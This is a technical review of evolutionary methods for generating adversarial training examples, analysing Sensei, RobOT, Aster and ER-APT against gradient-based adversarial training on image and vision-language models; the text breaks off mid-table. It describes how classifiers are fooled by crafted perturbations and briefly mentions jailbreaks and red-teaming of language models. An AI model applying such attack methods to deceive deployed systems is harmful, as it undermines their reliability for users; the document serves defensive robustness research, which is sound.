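# Evolved synthetic training examples and adversarial robustness: whether selection, crossover and mutation help or harm

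## Evolutionary operators, adversarial examples and how the two meet in training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Faint noise on a photograph, a few swapped words in a film review or some harmless code added to a malicious program can change a classifier's answer without changing the right answer. The usual remedy is to add such inputs, correctly labelled, to the training data. Most methods find them by following the model's gradient, which shows how to change the input to raise the model's error fastest. Other methods use ideas from evolutionary computation. They keep a set of candidate inputs, select the ones the model handles worst, combine them, change them at random and repeat. A training example made this way is an evolved example. Researchers have tested whether training on evolved examples makes models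 harder to fool, using images, text, programs, network traffic and prompts for language models.

Small changes to an input can have a large effect on a model's output because their effects add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed this for a linear model, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and sums the results. Suppose an attacker can change each of *n* features by at most ε, and raises those with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights by that amount. If the weights have average size *m*, the sum increases by ε*mn*. This total grows with the number of features, and a photograph has many thousands. In the paper's demonstration, a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s went from 1.6% error to 99% after each pixel was changed by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can still read the altered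 digits.

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. The perturbation limit caps the size of the change, for instance at 1/255 per pixel value. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe a white-box attacker as one with full access to the network and its defence. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs.

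A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack or set of perturbations. *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter measure, counting a test image only if the model classifies every one of its variants correctly. Robust accuracy measured with one attack is an upper bound, since a better attack can only lower it. Researchers therefore use standard test batteries such as AutoAttack, and adaptive attacks designed for the particular defence.

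### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Training on inputs altered to raise the model's loss (its numerical measure of error), with their correct labels, is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

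Here *x* is an input, *y* its label, *D* the data distribution, θ the model's parameters and *L* the loss. *S* is the set of perturbations δ that the threat model allows. The inner step (the max) searches for the allowed variant of *x* with the highest loss, which is the same problem an attacker faces. The outer step (the min) adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on that variant, much as ordinary training does on the original input. If the loss stayed small for every δ in *S*, no allowed attack could succeed. In practice nobody solves the inner step exactly for a deep network, so the strength of this guarantee depends on how well the search finds high-loss perturbations.

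The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It takes repeated steps of size α in the direction that raises the loss, and after each step the projection Π pulls the result back inside the limit:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients alone would do much better. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their trained networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The following year, Athalye and colleagues examined nine newly published defences and got past seven of them, six completely. They also tested PGD-based adversarial training, which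 kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It remains the most widely used strategy, according to Gonçalves et al. (2026) in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. It also takes a lot of computation, and *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) attributes all of the increase over ordinary training to the inner search.

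Adding random noise to the training data gave little or no protection against adversarial examples when Goodfellow and colleagues tested it as a control. Their network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training. After training with random noise of the same maximum size, the error was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. The effects of random noise on the network mostly cancel out, and sometimes the noise makes the input easier to classify. Evolutionary methods also begin with random noise, so any gain has to come from what happens to the noise afterwards.

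### The evolutionary loop

*Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the generic evolutionary loop. The algorithm starts with a population of candidates. In each generation, it scores them with a fitness function, selects parents by score, produces offspring by crossover and mutation, and chooses which candidates survive into the next generation. It ends when a stopping rule applies.

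*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), an early attack on image classifiers, starts from copies of one image, each with different random noise inside the perturbation limit. Fitness is high when the model gives a high probability to the attacker's chosen wrong class and low probabilities to all the others. Fitter candidates are more likely to become parents, and the fittest one passes unchanged into the next generation. Crossover builds a child by taking each feature from one of two parents, with a higher chance of taking it from the fitter one. Mutation adds noise to a few features, and clipping then brings the child back within the limit. When the aim is to make training data, the fitness is more often just the model's loss on the candidate, and the loop becomes another way of doing the inner step of the min-max problem.

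The loop never needs a gradient, which is useful when gradients don't exist. Words are discrete, so PGD can't take small steps from one to another. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) used a genetic algorithm to choose word substitutions for this sort of reason, and the approach is still in use. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) proposes a new genetic algorithm whose mutation step draws replacement words from a map of word meanings.

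Gradients can also be misleading even when they exist. Gao and colleagues found that an image classifier's loss varies so irregularly as the picture rotates and shifts that gradient steps do poorly. Some defences produce the same effect in pixel space. Athalye and colleagues list as causes operations with no derivative, randomness at test time, and very deep computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. One warning sign they give is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, which should not happen if the gradients are useful. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a later case, in which the loss surface was so spiky that plain gradient descent was unlikely to find adversarial examples.

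The most familiar argument for evolutionary search is that it works without access to the model's internals. This matters less in training than in attack, because a defender normally has the model's parameters and therefore its gradients, while an attacker may not. The case for evolution in training therefore has to rest on discrete inputs, difficult loss surfaces or a wish for variety. Even a missing gradient does not always rule out gradient methods, since Athalye and colleagues often got past operations without a derivative by substituting a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Dong and colleagues complain that studies of evolutionary attacks often change the representation, fitness function, feedback and query budget all at once, which makes it difficult to isolate how much evolution contributes to an attack's success.

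### A two-feature example

For example, suppose a classifier with two input features answers "positive" when $x_1 - x_2$ is above 0. The input (0.6, 0.5) has the label "positive", and the attacker may change each feature by up to 0.1. The loss is the logistic formula $\ln(1+e^{-(x_1-x_2)})$, which grows as the classifier's score, $x_1 - x_2$, moves toward the wrong answer.

| Candidate | Change | Altered input | $x_1 - x_2$ | Loss | Answer |
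|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0) | (0.60, 0.50) | 0.10 | 0.644 | positive |
| Parent A | (−0.08, +0.01) | (0.52, 0.51) | 0.01 | 0.688 | positive |
| Parent B | (−0.01, +0.07) | (0.59, 0.57) | 0.02 | 0.683 | positive |
| Crossover child | (−0.08, +0.07) | (0.52, 0.57) | −0.05 | 0.718 | negative |
| Gradient step | (−0.10, +0.10) | (0.50, 0.60) | −0.10 | 0.744 | negative |

Neither parent fools the classifier, but both have a higher loss than the original, so selection keeps them. Parent A has a useful change to the first feature, and parent B has a useful change to the second. The child combines these two changes and fools the classifier. The opposite combination, (−0.01, +0.01), would have been worse than either parent, and selection would have dropped it.

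The kind of crossover matters. Some methods average the parents instead of swapping their features, and no weighted average of A and B would work here because $x_1 - x_2$ would always lie between 0.01 and 0.02. Something similar can happen in real networks. When Mądry and colleagues followed the straight line between two high-loss points that PGD had found, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above that of a random point.

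The last row of the table shows the result of a single full-sized step along the sign of the gradient, which finds the worst allowed input for a linear classifier like this one. Evolution takes longer and, at this stage, has found a weaker attack. It is worth using only where the gradient is unavailable or unreliable.

The child (0.52, 0.57) enters training with the label "positive", and the outer step moves the classifier's boundary towards putting that point on the positive side. This is an improvement only if the child's true label is positive, which the algorithm never checks. If the true rule is "positive when $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$", the child is negative, the classifier was right, and training has taught the model an error. The original input was 0.10 above the boundary and the limit allows a fall of 0.20, so the limit was too large to guarantee that the label stayed correct. Goodfellow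 and colleagues acknowledged this feature of adversarial training, comparing it to "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

### How evolved examples enter training

Fresh replacement matches the min-max formula most closely. In every epoch, or full pass through the training data, the training program replaces each input with a hard variant found against the current model. Sensei, the tool Gao and colleagues built, does this and advances its search by one generation per epoch.

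A simpler method is to finish training a model, search for inputs that fool it, add them to the data as a fixed batch and retrain. But an input that fooled the old model may no longer fool it after a few updates, and the retrained model will have new weaknesses that the batch doesn't cover. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on rotated, shifted and otherwise altered images, replacing the examples with fresh ones during training gave robust accuracy 10 to 27 percentage points higher than retraining, depending on the dataset. Retraining ran for only five additional epochs, though, so some of that gap may come from the training schedule rather than the age of the examples.

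Fine-tuning adjusts part or all of a model that has already been trained, often one too large to retrain from scratch. In *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models*, Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025) keep the pre-trained model's weights fixed and tune only a small set of learned vectors fed in with the input. They renew their evolved examples at every iteration. Others fine-tune on a collection of examples made beforehand, as in Rainbow Teaming, a method for language models that Dong and colleagues review. *NERO-Net* (2026) also uses evolution to improve robustness, but it evolves the network's architecture rather than its training data.

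### Attackers and natural variation

Gao and colleagues distinguish robustness to an attacker, who may alter a few pixels chosen to cause an error, from robustness to natural variation, such as fog, a change of light or a slightly tilted camera. The min-max formula covers both, with a different set *S* for each. Sensei applies it to natural variation, for example by searching for the worst rotation of a traffic sign, even though no attacker is rotating the sign.

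A good result on one kind of robustness is weak evidence about the other. Even among pixel attacks, Athalye and colleagues note that training only against changes with a per-pixel limit gives limited protection against attacks that are limited in another way. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, treats small perturbations, natural shifts in the data and jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to produce objectionable content) as separate problems with separate algorithms. Worst-case scores matter against an attacker, who will look for the worst case. A camera on the road will rarely meet the worst angle by chance, so a low worst-case score may understate how well the model does there.

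### Why the answer could go either way

The case for evolved examples is that they train a model on inputs it gets wrong, paired with the correct answers. Adversarial training in general has improved robustness this way, and sometimes accuracy on ordinary inputs too. On MNIST, it cut the error of Goodfellow and colleagues' network on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. If evolutionary search can find hard examples where gradient methods can't, it might extend these benefits to data such as text and programs. However, *RobOT*, a 2021 work on testing deep-learning systems, cautions that retraining on generated test cases should not be assumed to improve robustness.

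The most obvious danger is that altering an input can make its label wrong. A search that rewards high loss selects these mislabeled inputs as readily as inputs the model gets wrong. In text, substituting a single word can turn praise into complaint. For that reason, *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) had three people label each altered text that was checked, and counted it as valid only if the majority agreed with the original label. Having people label every example in every epoch would be impractical for most training pipelines.

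It is less clear whether evolving a population makes adversarial examples more diverse. Jia and colleagues argue that it does, because a population covers more of the space than PGD examples, each of which is produced by following a single gradient direction. They also argue that models trained on PGD examples overfit to particular attack patterns. The diversity claim seems plausible for the first few generations, but selection reduces variety, because a loop that keeps breeding from its top scorers tends to fill up with near-copies. In the two-feature example, every candidate would eventually converge on the corner at (−0.10, +0.10). How much variety survives depends on the mutation rate and on how early the search stops.

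A model can also learn to resist the search without becoming robust. Networks trained against a one-step gradient attack have learned to produce misleading gradients, so that this attack fails while others succeed. A gradient-free search avoids that failure, but a model could still adapt to one set of mutation operators, such as substitutions from a fixed list of synonyms, and remain vulnerable to other changes. Dong and colleagues note more generally that a defence effective against one type of attack may perform poorly against another.

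The gain in clean accuracy on MNIST does not hold everywhere. When Robey trained networks of two sizes on CIFAR-10, increasing the weight on robustness raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy in both.

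## Image classifiers trained on evolved rotations, shifts and lighting changes: Sensei

A classifier that does well on upright photographs often fails on slightly tilted ones. In an example from Gao and colleagues, rotating a picture of a traffic sign by one degree made a network misread it. Gradient steps do poorly on rotations and shifts, so evolution may help more with these than with pixel changes. Gao and colleagues published Sensei in 2020 to prepare networks for this kind of natural variation, and did not test it against an attacker.

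### How Sensei evolves a training image

In Sensei, each candidate is a list of settings, such as a rotation of 5 degrees and a shift of 2 pixels, which the program applies to an image one after another. Sensei uses six transformations, each with a fixed range.

| Transformation | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Rotation | −30 to 30 degrees |
| Shift, horizontal or vertical | up to 10% of the image's size |
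| Horizontal shear | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Zoom | 0.9 to 1.1 times |
| Brightness | −32 to 32 added to every pixel |
| Contrast | 0.8 to 1.2 times the pixel values |

In the first epoch, the network trains on the original images. Sensei also draws a random population of lists for each image. From the second epoch on, it goes through these steps for every image:

1. It makes new lists from the current ones, using crossover with a set probability and mutation otherwise. It rejects any list with a setting outside its range and makes another.
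2. It applies each new list to the original image and computes the network's loss on the result, using the original label.
3. It puts the variant with the highest loss into the training data in place of the image.
4. It keeps the lists with the highest losses as parents for the next epoch.

Applying every list of transformations to the original image helps keep the label correct. If Sensei transformed the previous epoch's variant instead, rotations of 30 degrees could add up until a 6 on a house number became a 9. Apart from the fixed ranges, Sensei has no check that the label is still correct.

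Mutation changes one randomly chosen setting. Crossover picks a random number *r* and joins the first *r* settings of one parent to the remaining settings of the other. The paper's example uses *r* = 2, but the child shown does not follow this rule.

| List | Rotation | Shift | Shear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.15 |
| Parent 2 | −1 | −3 | 0.1 |
| Child according to the rule, *r* = 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
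| Child as printed | 1 | −3 | 0.1 |

The printed child is what *r* = 1 would give. Parent 1 also has a shear of −0.15, which is outside the allowed range. Both look like mistakes in the text rather than bugs in the program.

### How much evolution adds

Gao and colleagues tested Sensei on 15 networks and five datasets: German traffic signs, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10, house numbers from street photographs, and faces labelled by age and gender. They ran each experiment five times and averaged the results.

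The Sensei study compared four ways of training. Standard training uses only the original images. Random augmentation replaces each image with one random variant per epoch. Worst-of-10, which Engstrom and colleagues proposed in 2019, draws ten random variants of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. Sensei ran with a population of ten, so it tried as many variants per epoch as worst-of-10. The main difference is that Sensei builds on the hardest settings from the previous epoch, while worst-of-10 starts afresh each time.

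The table gives average robust accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the network classifies every variant of it correctly. The three-transformation test uses rotation, shift and shear.

| Training | Three transformations | Gain over previous row | Six transformations | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.84% | | 0.51% | |
| Random augmentation | 65.75% | 60.91 points | 43.76% | 43.25 points |
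| Worst-of-10 | 75.33% | 9.58 points | 59.38% | 15.62 points |
| Sensei | 79.89% | 4.56 points | 65.99% | 6.61 points |

Most of the improvement comes from random variation, which accounts for about 61 of the 75 points between standard training and Sensei with three transformations. Choosing the worst of ten variants (worst-of-10) adds about 10 more, and evolution adds fewer than 5. But Sensei beat worst-of-10 on every network, by 1.7 to 7.7 points with three transformations and by 1.6 to 11.9 points with six. Evolution's contribution also looks larger relative to the remaining errors, since it reduced the share of images that failed the three-transformation test by nearly a fifth.

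Evolution adds more when there are more settings to search. The six-transformation test left out the two face networks because colour changes affect faces too strongly. This does not explain the difference between the three- and six-transformation results, because Sensei's advantage with three transformations is still about 4.5 points without those networks.

Random variation helped far more here than in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on digits, where random noise gave almost no protection. The number of dimensions probably explains the difference. A variant in Sensei depends on only three to six numbers, so random draws soon cover the possibilities, whereas random noise on thousands of pixels almost never lands near the worst combination.

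The same reasoning suggests why worst-of-10 is difficult to beat. On average, the hardest of ten random draws has a higher loss than 10/11, or about 91%, of the variants the sampler could draw. Evolution can do better only by finding variants in the remaining 9%, although the hardest of these may be much harder than the rest. Dong and colleagues consider evolutionary search particularly useful when changes must satisfy semantic, structural or functional constraints. But Sensei's constraints are simple ranges, which random sampling can satisfy without search.

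Another method achieved a similar gain without evolution. It keeps the random draws of worst-of-10 and adds a penalty to the training loss that encourages the network to treat an image and its variants alike. In a rough comparison on CIFAR-10 with two transformations, this method reduced the error by 21.9% relative to worst-of-10, and Sensei reduced it by 23.5%. The figures come from different software and slightly different networks, so the small gap is weak evidence that Sensei is better.

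### Population size and the role of crossover

Larger populations improved the results, but with diminishing returns. On one traffic-sign network, robust accuracy was 83.21% with 3 candidates per image, 86.10% with 5 and 88.70% with 10. Increasing the number to 30 added less than a percentage point and made training take almost three times as long.

Evolution also needed fewer candidates than random sampling to get similar results. Worst-of-10 reached 83.30% on the same network, so three evolved candidates did about as well as ten random ones. On a CIFAR-10 network, five evolved candidates were enough to beat worst-of-10, with 65.73% against 64.90%. Training with five candidates takes about half as long as training with ten. Gao and colleagues did not try worst-of-20 or worst-of-30, so it is unclear whether random sampling would do as well as evolution with more draws.

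They also did not test crossover separately from mutation. They varied the population size, the fitness function and the rule for skipping images, but every run used both operators, and the paper does not give the crossover probability. The gain could therefore come from crossover, from mutation, or from keeping the hardest settings from one epoch to the next.

Crossover may not matter much here. It only recombines settings already in the population, so any new rotation angle after the first draw has to come from mutation. With three settings, there are only two places to cut the list, because *r* = 3 copies the first parent. A fair test would compare Sensei with a mutation-only version that tries the same number of variants.

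### Retraining, training time and clean accuracy

Sensei's advantage over one-off retraining was greatest on CIFAR-10, where its robust accuracy was 70.70%, compared with 43.72% for retraining, although both had the same number of variants to choose from. Random augmentation averaged about 57% on the same four networks. Adding hard examples only in the last five epochs was therefore less effective than using random ones throughout training.

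Sensei takes about as long to train as worst-of-10, because both compute the loss on ten variants per image. On traffic signs, Sensei took 18.8 minutes and worst-of-10 took 18.4. These times exclude transforming the images, which ran in parallel on a separate processor.

A faster version, Sensei-SA, skips an image while the network's loss on it and its variants stays below 0.001. This reduced training time on traffic signs to 11.9 minutes and lowered robust accuracy from 88.18% to 86.13%. On faces it saved almost no time, because age is hard to judge and few images met the condition. A looser rule, which skipped an image once the network classified all its variants correctly, gave a robust accuracy of 49.35% on CIFAR-10, compared with 69.40% for the loss rule. This suggests that images a network already classifies correctly can still be useful for training if its loss on them is not yet very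 low.

Clean accuracy rose on four of the five datasets and fell on Fashion-MNIST, from 92.77% to 89.53%. It rose from 87.98% to 90.93% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.40% to 88.30% on faces. The baseline networks were trained without augmentation, so the gains may come from the added variety rather than from evolution. The paper doesn't report clean accuracy for random augmentation or worst-of-10, which would have shown whether evolution was responsible.

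The most important limit on these results is that training and testing used the same transformations over the same ranges. The scores measure how well a network handles the kinds of changes it was trained on, and are weak evidence about fog, motion blur or a new kind of camera. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not extend to other sources of variation. They do not report how many variants of each test image a network had to classify correctly. Each additional variant is another chance to fail, so their percentages cannot be compared directly with those of other studies.

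### Neuron coverage and gradient attacks

Sensei adapts an idea from fuzzing, a way of testing software by running it on many mutated inputs. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the program's code. For neural networks, researchers replaced code coverage with neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. They hoped inputs with new activation patterns would expose new errors, and that retraining on those inputs would fix the errors.

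Gao and colleagues also tested Sensei with neuron coverage instead of loss as the fitness function. Robust accuracy fell by 3 points on traffic signs and changed by less than 1 point on the other four datasets, while training took 50% longer. This version still beat worst-of-10 on all five datasets, even though worst-of-10 selects directly for high loss. Either coverage is a good substitute for loss on these images, or part of Sensei's advantage does not come from picking the variant with the highest loss.

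Retraining on examples from coverage-guided testing did much worse against gradient attacks. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) retrained eight networks this way and then attacked them with PGD. One network learned nothing useful during retraining, and the other seven correctly classified between 0% and 1.1% of the attacked images. After adversarial training with PGD, the eight networks scored between 9.6% and 50.6%.

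Retraining did raise those seven networks' accuracy on further coverage-guided examples, by 1 to 7 points. PGD training slightly raised accuracy on the coverage-guided examples for the three handwritten-digit networks, but lowered it for the five CIFAR-10 and house-number networks. Each kind of training mainly protected against its own kind of change, which is not very surprising because the coverage-guided tool rotates, blurs and brightens whole images, while PGD makes small changes to individual pixels.

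That mismatch could make coverage look worse than it is, but Yan and colleagues also tested coverage more directly. They added adversarial images to the training data in ten batches of 250, choosing those that raised coverage most. Coverage increased with every batch, but robustness did not improve steadily. They also designed a gradient attack that limited the change in coverage, and it still succeeded almost every time. A network can therefore make errors on inputs that change coverage little, and a coverage-guided search does not favor those inputs.

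*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also found a weak negative correlation (−0.16 to −0.29) between neuron coverage and a standard robustness score. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated Yan and colleagues' work and confirmed that coverage-driven methods are less effective than gradient-based ones. Coverage probably worked in Sensei because every candidate was already the kind of image used in the test, so the choice among candidates mattered less.

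### Fuzzing guided by loss: RobOT and Aster

*RobOT* responded to these findings in 2021 by using loss to guide fuzzing and by testing the retrained networks with gradient attacks. Raw loss has a drawback as a measure of how useful an example is, because some images have high-loss variants that are easy to find and do not generalise well. RobOT therefore also measures how close a candidate is to the worst point in its own neighbourhood. For a limit of ε per pixel, the measure is

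$$c(x') = \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_1 - \langle x' - x,\; g\rangle$$

where *x* is the original image, *x′* the candidate and *g* the gradient of the loss at *x′*. The first term is the most that the loss could rise within the limit if it had that slope everywhere. The second is the part of this rise that the candidate has already achieved. The measure is therefore zero when the candidate has nothing left to gain by following the gradient.

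In the two-feature example of the previous section, with ε = 0.1, parent A scores about 0.055, the crossover child scores about 0.026, and the corner reached by the gradient step scores exactly 0. An evolutionary search could use this measure to decide when to stop, but computing it requires the gradient. RobOT, which uses the measure as guidance, reports a 67.02% increase in adversarial robustness, measured with PGD and a one-step gradient attack.

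*Aster* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2023) applied fuzzing to networks trained with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Existing fuzzers often failed to find adversarial examples for these networks. Aster gives the fuzzers better starting images. It lists the images that mixup blended with each training image, nudges the training image slightly towards them, and keeps the changes that make the network's prediction less like its original one. Crossover joins part of one image's list to part of another's, rather than combining the images themselves.

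Wang and colleagues then used three existing fuzzers, including RobOT, to turn these starting images into adversarial examples, and retrained the networks on those examples together with the original data. With RobOT and the longest time budget, accuracy on PGD images rose by 46.25 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.07 points when RobOT started from the original images. On CIFAR-100, the increases were 18.91 and 13.92 points. The paper's headline average improvements of 55% and 40% are relative, so the 5-point difference on CIFAR-100 counts as a 36% improvement.

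The test was also easier than a real attack. Wang and colleagues made the attack images once, against each network before retraining, and reused them to test the retrained network. An attacker would make new images for the retrained network, and these would probably fool it more often. The experiment also didn't include ordinary adversarial training with PGD, or Aster without its crossover step, for comparison. It provides some evidence that better starting images lead to better training data, but hardly any about what evolution contributes.

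### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods search a wider space than rotations and lighting changes. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) evolves the numerical codes from which a generative network produces whole images, to assess how robust classifiers are rather than to retrain them. Such images could be more varied than Sensei's, but a search that can change the entire picture lacks the fixed ranges that help keep Sensei's labels correct.

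Coverage-guided fuzzing still mainly targets natural variation. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared seven coverage criteria on four image datasets, using changes such as fog, rain, blur and brightness. It set no strict limit on pixel changes because it was not a study of adversarial attacks. Retraining on the fuzzed images raised accuracy on other fuzzed images by 77.53 points on average and lowered clean accuracy by 0.37 points.

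This gain is much larger than Sensei's 4.56-point advantage over worst-of-10, but the two are measured from different baselines. The fuzzer searches for images that the original network gets wrong, so that network is bound to do badly on them. A closer comparison is the 75-point gap between standard training and Sensei, most of which random variation could produce by itself.

The choice of coverage criterion made only a modest difference to robustness, consistent with the earlier studies. But it made a large difference to the time required, which ranged from about 128 minutes on average for the fastest criterion to more than two days for the slowest.

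Vekariya and colleagues also found that fuzzers tend to concentrate on a few starting images. TensorFuzz found errors from only 7% of the starting images, DeepHunter from 65%, and a new rule that spreads the effort more evenly from 78%. Sensei avoids this problem by keeping a separate population for every training image, so easy and hard images never compete for a place in the search.

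## Vision-language models trained on evolved pixel perturbations: ER-APT

Sensei searches a handful of settings for each image, but an attack on individual pixels has many thousands, too many for random changes to be much use. ER-APT, which Jia and colleagues published in 2025, therefore starts with gradient steps and refines the results with selection, mutation and crossover. The main question is whether those operators add anything that extra gradient computation would not.

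### Prompt tuning

CLIP is a vision-language model that turns images and text into vectors. To classify an image, it compares the image's vector with the vector for each class description, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the closest. Prompt tuning trains only a few extra vectors, called prompts, which enter the network along with the image and the text.

Untuned CLIP has almost no resistance to pixel attacks. The version Jia and colleagues used correctly classified 61.91% of unaltered images, averaged over 11 datasets, but only 4.26% under a 100-step PGD attack that changed each pixel value by at most 1/255. A change of 1/255 is a single brightness level and too small to see, so the altered images are much less likely to be mislabeled than Sensei's rotated ones.

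### How ER-APT evolves a perturbation

For each training image, ER-APT draws nine random perturbations within the limit ε = 1/255. It then repeats the following round, in which Π again stands for projection back inside the limit:

1. **Gradient step.** Each perturbation moves by α = 1/255 in the direction that raises the loss: $\delta_i \leftarrow \Pi\big(\delta_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{\delta_i} L(x+\delta_i, y))\big)$.
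2. **Selection.** The three perturbations with the highest loss survive.
3. **Mutation.** Each survivor produces a copy with uniform random noise added to every pixel value: $\delta_m = \Pi(\delta_s + \xi)$, where ξ lies between −0.1ε and 0.1ε.
4. **Crossover.** Three more perturbations come from weighted averages of two survivors: $\delta_c = \Pi(\lambda\delta_{p} + (1-\lambda)\delta_{q})$, with a random weight λ between 0 and 1.

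The three survivors, three mutants and three averages make up the next population of nine. ER-APT runs two rounds, to match the two PGD steps of the methods it competes with. After the last round, only the three survivors go into training. (The paper's training formula averages over the whole population, but its text limits training to the survivors.)

ER-APT then trains the prompts to minimize a weighted sum of two losses. One is the usual classification loss on the unaltered image. The other measures how much CLIP's class probabilities for the altered image differ from those for the unaltered one. Earlier methods fixed the weights at 1.0 and 1.5. ER-APT adjusts them after the second epoch, giving more weight to whichever loss is falling more slowly.

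The adjustment is usually small. If the classification loss falls by 20% from one epoch to the next and the other loss falls by 10%, the weights become about 0.95 and 1.57. The adjustment is a separate invention from the evolutionary search and complicates the comparison with other methods.

### How much room two rounds leave for evolution

Mutation and crossover can affect training only through the first round. ER-APT trains only on survivors, so the mutants and averages produced in the second round come too late to be used. Those from the first round enter the second, but there they go through another gradient step as large as the whole perturbation limit.

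That step can erase most of what mutation and crossover did. For example, suppose the gradient for one pixel value is positive throughout, with changes to that value measured in units of ε. Survivor A started at 0.3, so the first gradient step took it to 1.3 and projection brought it back to 1. Survivor B started at −0.6 and moved to 0.4.

| Candidate | Before the second gradient step | After it |
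|---|---|---|
| Survivor A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Survivor B | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Mutant of B | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Average of A and B, λ = 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

All four candidates end up nearly the same, except possibly at pixels where the sign of the gradient varies between candidates or changes after the first step. Such pixels may be common, since Jia and colleagues argue that the loss of a vision-language model is highly nonlinear. But they do not report how different the three final perturbations are, although the paper's theorem on diversity depends on this difference.

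Averaging is also a weak form of crossover for this purpose, as the two-feature example showed. The average of two allowed perturbations is always within the limit, so the projection in the crossover formula never changes it.

Selection is less affected. Choosing three of nine perturbations by loss makes the training examples harder whether or not mutation and crossover contribute anything.

### Results against FAP

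Jia and colleagues mainly compared ER-APT with FAP, proposed by Zhou and colleagues in 2024, which had been the strongest method of this kind. FAP also trains prompts for both the image and the text, but makes one perturbation per image with PGD. The 11 datasets cover everyday objects, pets, flowers, food, cars, aircraft, textures, scenes, human actions and satellite images. In most experiments, Jia and colleagues tuned the prompts on 16 images per class for ten epochs and averaged the results over three random seeds.

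Three kinds of test compared ER-APT with FAP. One used the same classes for tuning and testing. Another split each dataset into base classes, used for tuning, and new classes, which appeared only in the test. The last tuned the prompts on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and tested them on all 11 datasets. The table gives ER-APT's average advantage over FAP in percentage points, with robust accuracy measured by 100-step PGD (PGD-100).

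| Test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same classes | +1.28 | +1.61 |
| Base classes | +1.24 | +3.76 |
| New classes | +4.30 | +4.43 |
| Tuned on ImageNet only | +1.63 | +1.31 |

Clean and robust accuracy both rose in every test, which is unusual for a method meant to improve robustness. When tuning and testing used the same classes, ER-APT had the best robust accuracy on 10 of the 11 datasets. Its average clean accuracy was 66.60%, against 65.32% for FAP, though it did worse than FAP on the satellite pictures (79.13% against 81.70%).

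Part of ER-APT's gain in robust accuracy on new classes comes from its higher accuracy on unaltered images. FAP's prompts classified 49.58% of these images correctly before the attack and 21.86% after it, so about 44% of the correct answers stayed correct. If the same share had stayed correct with ER-APT, its higher clean accuracy would have raised robust accuracy by about 1.9 points. The actual gain was 4.43 points, because about 49% of its correct answers stayed correct. By the same calculation, higher clean accuracy accounts for less than one point of the 3.76-point gain on base classes.

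ER-APT improves clean accuracy over FAP, but not over untuned CLIP. In the test with prompts tuned on ImageNet, its clean accuracy was 49.39%, more than 12 points below untuned CLIP's. On the satellite pictures, clean accuracy fell from 45.20% with untuned CLIP to 16.73% with ER-APT. But average robust accuracy rose from 4.26% to about 25.5%.

ER-APT also takes longer to train. On four datasets where Jia and colleagues timed both methods, it took 1.42 to 1.68 times as long, for example 42 minutes instead of 25 on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects. This increase is modest, given that nine perturbations need nine times as many gradients at each step. A graphics processor can probably work on all nine at once. If so, the increase could be larger on hardware that is already fully occupied.

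### Sensitivity to the settings

The 1.61-point gain looks less secure when compared with the effect of small changes to ER-APT's settings. Jia and colleagues varied the population size on three datasets: OxfordPets, Caltech101 and DTD, a set of textures.

| Population size | OxfordPets | Caltech101 | DTD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 43.13% | 69.07% | 31.43% | 47.88% |
| 9 | 43.50% | 70.53% | 32.03% | 48.69% |
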